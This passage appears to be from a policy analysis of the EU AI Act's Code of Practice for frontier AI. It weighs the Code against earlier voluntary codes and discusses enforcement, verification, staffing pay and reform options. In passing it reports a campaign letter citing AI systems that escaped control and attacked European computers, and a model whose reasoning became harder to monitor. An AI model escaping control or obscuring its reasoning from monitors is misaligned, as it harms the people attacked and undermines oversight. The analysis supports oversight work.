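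These scores are rough judgments, and someone else might score a few cells differently, but the disinformation code under the DSA would probably still come first. It has one of the shortest records, since it became a benchmark only in July 2025. Product standards have the longest record but the fewest matches.

The total also does not show which features matter for a particular question. For enforcement, the binding duty and the single supervisor matter most, so the DSA fines are a good precedent even though none was for breaking a code. The platforms' reports on disinformation are more useful for predicting how companies will describe a risk that nobody can measure. The PIP scandal comes from the least similar category, but it is the best example of a company hiding a dangerous fault from a checker it paid.

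Carl Vander Maelen, a legal scholar at Ghent University, has studied how voluntary texts under the GDPR have come to resemble law, with stronger obligations in practice, more precise wording, and more delegation of authority. Griffin draws on this work and expects DSA codes to go further in the same direction, partly because private auditors check compliance with them. The AI Code is very precise on cybersecurity and incident deadlines, but it delegates less than the DSA codes because no private auditor has to certify each year that a developer kept its commitments.

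According to a commentary from Leibniz HBI, a German media research institute, signatories developed DSA codes before legislators had approved the law's final text. The AI Code's drafters started with a finished law, so they knew which duties the Code had to explain.

### Why the record may be too gloomy

The car and charger pledges were not backed by law for more than a decade, while AI developers have had binding safety duties since August 2025. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, calls the AI Act a strong basis for dealing with the risks of AI agents. Griffin gives a more specific reason for optimism, which is that companies can interpret a vague duty to suit themselves, but a detailed code gives the authority something definite to hold them to.

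However, a legal duty does not guarantee quick enforcement. When Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová warned that the Commission would scrutinise its compliance "vigorously and urgently". The episode led Vander Maelen and Griffin to ask, in *Twitter's retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, whether such codes were really voluntary. The Commission fined the company two and a half years later, for other breaches. Meta, which has refused to sign the AI Code, could reasonably conclude that a stern warning from the Commission has few immediate consequences.

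Another reason for optimism is that a single office, the AI Office, supervises a handful of developers. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) describes a more complicated arrangement in Ireland, where ten agencies and departments enforce the product safety laws that overlap with the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and nine other bodies protect fundamental rights. The AI Office can ask a developer about its tests without first reconciling the views of nineteen authorities. It can also compare every developer's reports and demand access to the models, whereas TÜV mostly saw what PIP chose to show it.

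This advantage is limited. The Commission also supervises the largest platforms itself, yet its first three DSA fines took between 19 and 28 months. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Commission would also need help from national authorities if a company physically refused to cooperate.

Many developers were also doing part of what the Code requires before it existed. Carmakers had to redesign their engines to keep their promise, but a developer with a safety framework may only have to test more thoroughly and document more. Companies are still adding to their voluntary promises. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration published by the French presidency. They promised mechanisms for shutting models down, and outside testing "where appropriate". According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris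 Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

Voluntary practices can change quickly, though. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been made in good faith, but both were at the company's discretion. Companies' existing practices also make it harder to credit the Code with any improvement.

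### Why the record may be too hopeful

The regulated companies largely decide what counts as good practice. Gardhouse and colleagues object to how much discretion this gives the companies, and Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it has to enforce.

Griffin uses the sociologist Lauren Edelman's concept of "legal endogeneity" to describe how this could eventually change the law itself. Suppose a law requires "adequate" testing and most developers test for ten days. A court deciding what "adequate" means looks at what competent companies do, finds that they test for ten days, and accepts that as enough. The companies' practice then becomes the legal standard, even if nobody lobbied for it.

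A code written by outsiders can interrupt this process, which Griffin counts as one advantage of codes. The AI Code's guideline of 20 business days does not depend on how long companies currently test. But the Code sets few numbers for the hardest questions, such as how much risk is acceptable, so companies' habits are likely to have more influence on those.

Secrecy removes a source of outside pressure that helped in several earlier cases, when surgeons, campaigners and product testers exposed problems. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the AI Act gives citizens no right to sue for breaches, although they can sue under other laws. This and the limited public information leave supervision almost entirely to public authorities. Whistleblowers and business customers can complain to the AI Office, and an incident that harms another company is hard to hide, but a badly run test that harms nobody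 is much easier to miss.

There is no agreed measure of systemic risk, and better science may only partly solve this problem. Interface argues that without precise benchmarks, codes under the DSA are only weakly connected to the law they support. Martino Lena goes further, arguing that no method can settle what counts as "harmful" or as a good evaluation, because those are partly value judgments.

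The Temu and AliExpress cases suggest that the AI Office could fine a developer for a careless risk assessment without first agreeing on how to measure catastrophic risk. The Commission could show that both companies had assessed the risk badly, so it did not need to establish an acceptable number of dangerous chargers. This approach would work less well against a developer that assessed a risk carefully and then accepted too much of it.

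AI models also change faster than officials can finish a case. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes fairly stable risks, while an AI agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives after release. They also criticise the Code for giving little guidance on how to control agents, for instance through emergency stops. Safeguards can weaken quickly too. For example, OpenAI reported in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI released it anyway, relied mainly on the model's alignment, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability.

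If the AI Office took 19 months to reach a decision about a frontier model, as the Commission did in the Temu case, most customers would probably be using a newer model by then. The decision could still matter if it concerned the company's methods, which carry over from one model to the next. Codes are only somewhat easier to amend than laws. Griffin notes that 34 organisations needed just over a year to negotiate the 2022 disinformation code.

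Finally, most of the leading developers are American, and the US government opposes international regulation of AI. Uuk reports that President Donald Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax". Interface finds it unsurprising that platforms left parts of the disinformation code when doing so could please the US government. The problem of territory predates the current administration. In *From opt-in to obligation?*, Vander Maelen (2020) examined it in the use of codes to regulate global technology companies.

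Virkkunen responds that the EU will keep enforcing its rules. The fine on X is some evidence for this, because the Commission imposed it on an American company while Trump was president. But it was the smallest of the three DSA fines, and the other two were on Chinese companies. The breaches were different, though, and three fines are too few to show that the Commission treats American companies more gently. The pressure may also ease because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes their win will make a global agreement on AI more likely.

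### The open letter and industry's answer

Campaigners want the EU to use the powers it already has. In a November 2026 letter to the European Council, the body of member states' leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain describe a "seismic shift" in systemic risk that year. They cite both new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems that had escaped control attacked European computer systems. They want full enforcement, the capacity to verify companies' claims, and EU support for a "Technology Stability Board" for AI, an international body proposed by Canada. They argue that these measures would benefit European companies.

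Many business leaders want the EU to focus on reducing its rules. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 leaders in business, science and technology, calls the first round of changes to the EU's digital laws "a welcome start". Its signatories want "binding simplification" of the whole digital rulebook and far more investment. They accept that the EU must protect safety and fundamental rights, but object to doing so by "burying our innovators in bureaucracy".

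The two letters conflict less than they seem to. The business leaders do not single out the safety duties for frontier models, and on regulation they mainly ask for one set of rules across the EU, which is roughly what the AI Office provides for these models. Few European companies build such models, so most of the letter's supporters would not have to write a Safety and Security Framework. Their objection is stronger for a European company whose model barely crosses the computing threshold, because it would face the same duties as OpenAI with much less money and staff.

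### Verification and staff

The campaigners' most convincing point is that the Act's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. In earlier cases, such as PIP and Temu, officials often made progress when they obtained their own evidence. The equivalent for AI would be for officials to rerun a sample of a developer's tests.

To do this, the AI Office needs computing power as well as legal access. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unclear where that computing power would come from, while the UK's AI Security Institute has priority access to national supercomputers. Renting from a commercial cloud provider could create security risks when officials test dangerous capabilities. The Commission's July rules partly help by letting officials demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but inspectors who test a model on the developer's own machines have to trust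 those machines.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. The AI Office as a whole reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, including people who promote AI research and its use for social purposes. Pay is one obstacle to recruiting more. Gardhouse and colleagues compared annual base salaries for technical roles:

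| Employer | Base salary in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000, with some above 724,000 |

The comparison exaggerates the gap in take-home pay, because EU officials pay a separate EU tax instead of national income tax. The gap with the UK institute is still striking, since both are public bodies. Raising the pay of 100 specialists from the top of the EU range to the top of the British one would cost about $6.6 million a year, which is very little for the EU. The harder problem is that the AI Office must follow the Commission's general employment rules. Its recruitment is slow, partly because of internal procedures and pressure to balance nationalities.

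Gardhouse and Oueslati work for The Future Society, which helped organise the open letter, so their paper is not independent support for the letter's demands. But others can check its salary figures, which come from published pay scales and job sites.

### Changes to the rules

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory tests of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. The Code already requires outside evaluation, with exceptions, so a legal requirement would mainly affect companies that have not signed, such as Meta, and those that use the exceptions.

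Requiring evaluations would not by itself ensure good tests, since PIP was also required to use a certifier and the platforms were required to use auditors. A mandatory evaluation would be more reliable if the AI Office chose the evaluator and the developer paid. The developer could then not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one, as X was able to do with its auditor.

Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. A company would find it hard to deceive such a team by preparing well for a single inspection. But team members might grow sympathetic to the people they worked beside, so they would have to rotate. Most frontier development also happens in the United States, where EU officials would need the company's consent and probably the US government's tolerance.

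Restoring the Commission's power to give the Code "general validity" would probably achieve the least. The GDPR contains a similar power, but companies have produced few codes under it. General validity would not supply the missing evidence about what companies do. It could also drive signatories away, since the large platforms cut their commitments when the disinformation code was about to gain legal weight. Griffin's concern about legitimacy also applies, because rules on sensitive subjects would gain legal force without the debate that a law receives. If legislators want Meta to follow a particular rule, it would be more honest to put it in the Act.

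The case for fixed review dates is stronger. Lewis and colleagues argue that the Act should at first be a framework for learning, because regulators and companies are still finding out which measures work. The next revision of the Code could include Martino Lena's proposed list of judgment calls, which would also show the AI Office which companies are consistent outliers. A deadline would make it harder to postpone such changes.

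But the car agreement also had a fixed interim date, and its lenient target only hid the problem. For a review of the AI Code, the AI Office would need to set demanding questions in advance, such as whether outside evaluators got the access they asked for and how many companies used the exemption for similarly safe models. The review would also need a consequence for bad answers, such as the Commission starting work on binding common rules.

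A review every two years is too slow for test methods, but frequently rewriting the whole Code would give companies repeated chances to bargain or leave. The AI Office could avoid both problems by updating technical guidance every few months and keeping the main commitments unchanged between reviews. This would burden companies, especially smaller ones, by making them less certain which tests they need. But companies already accept such uncertainty in their own work, because a test designed for last year's model may reveal little about this year's.
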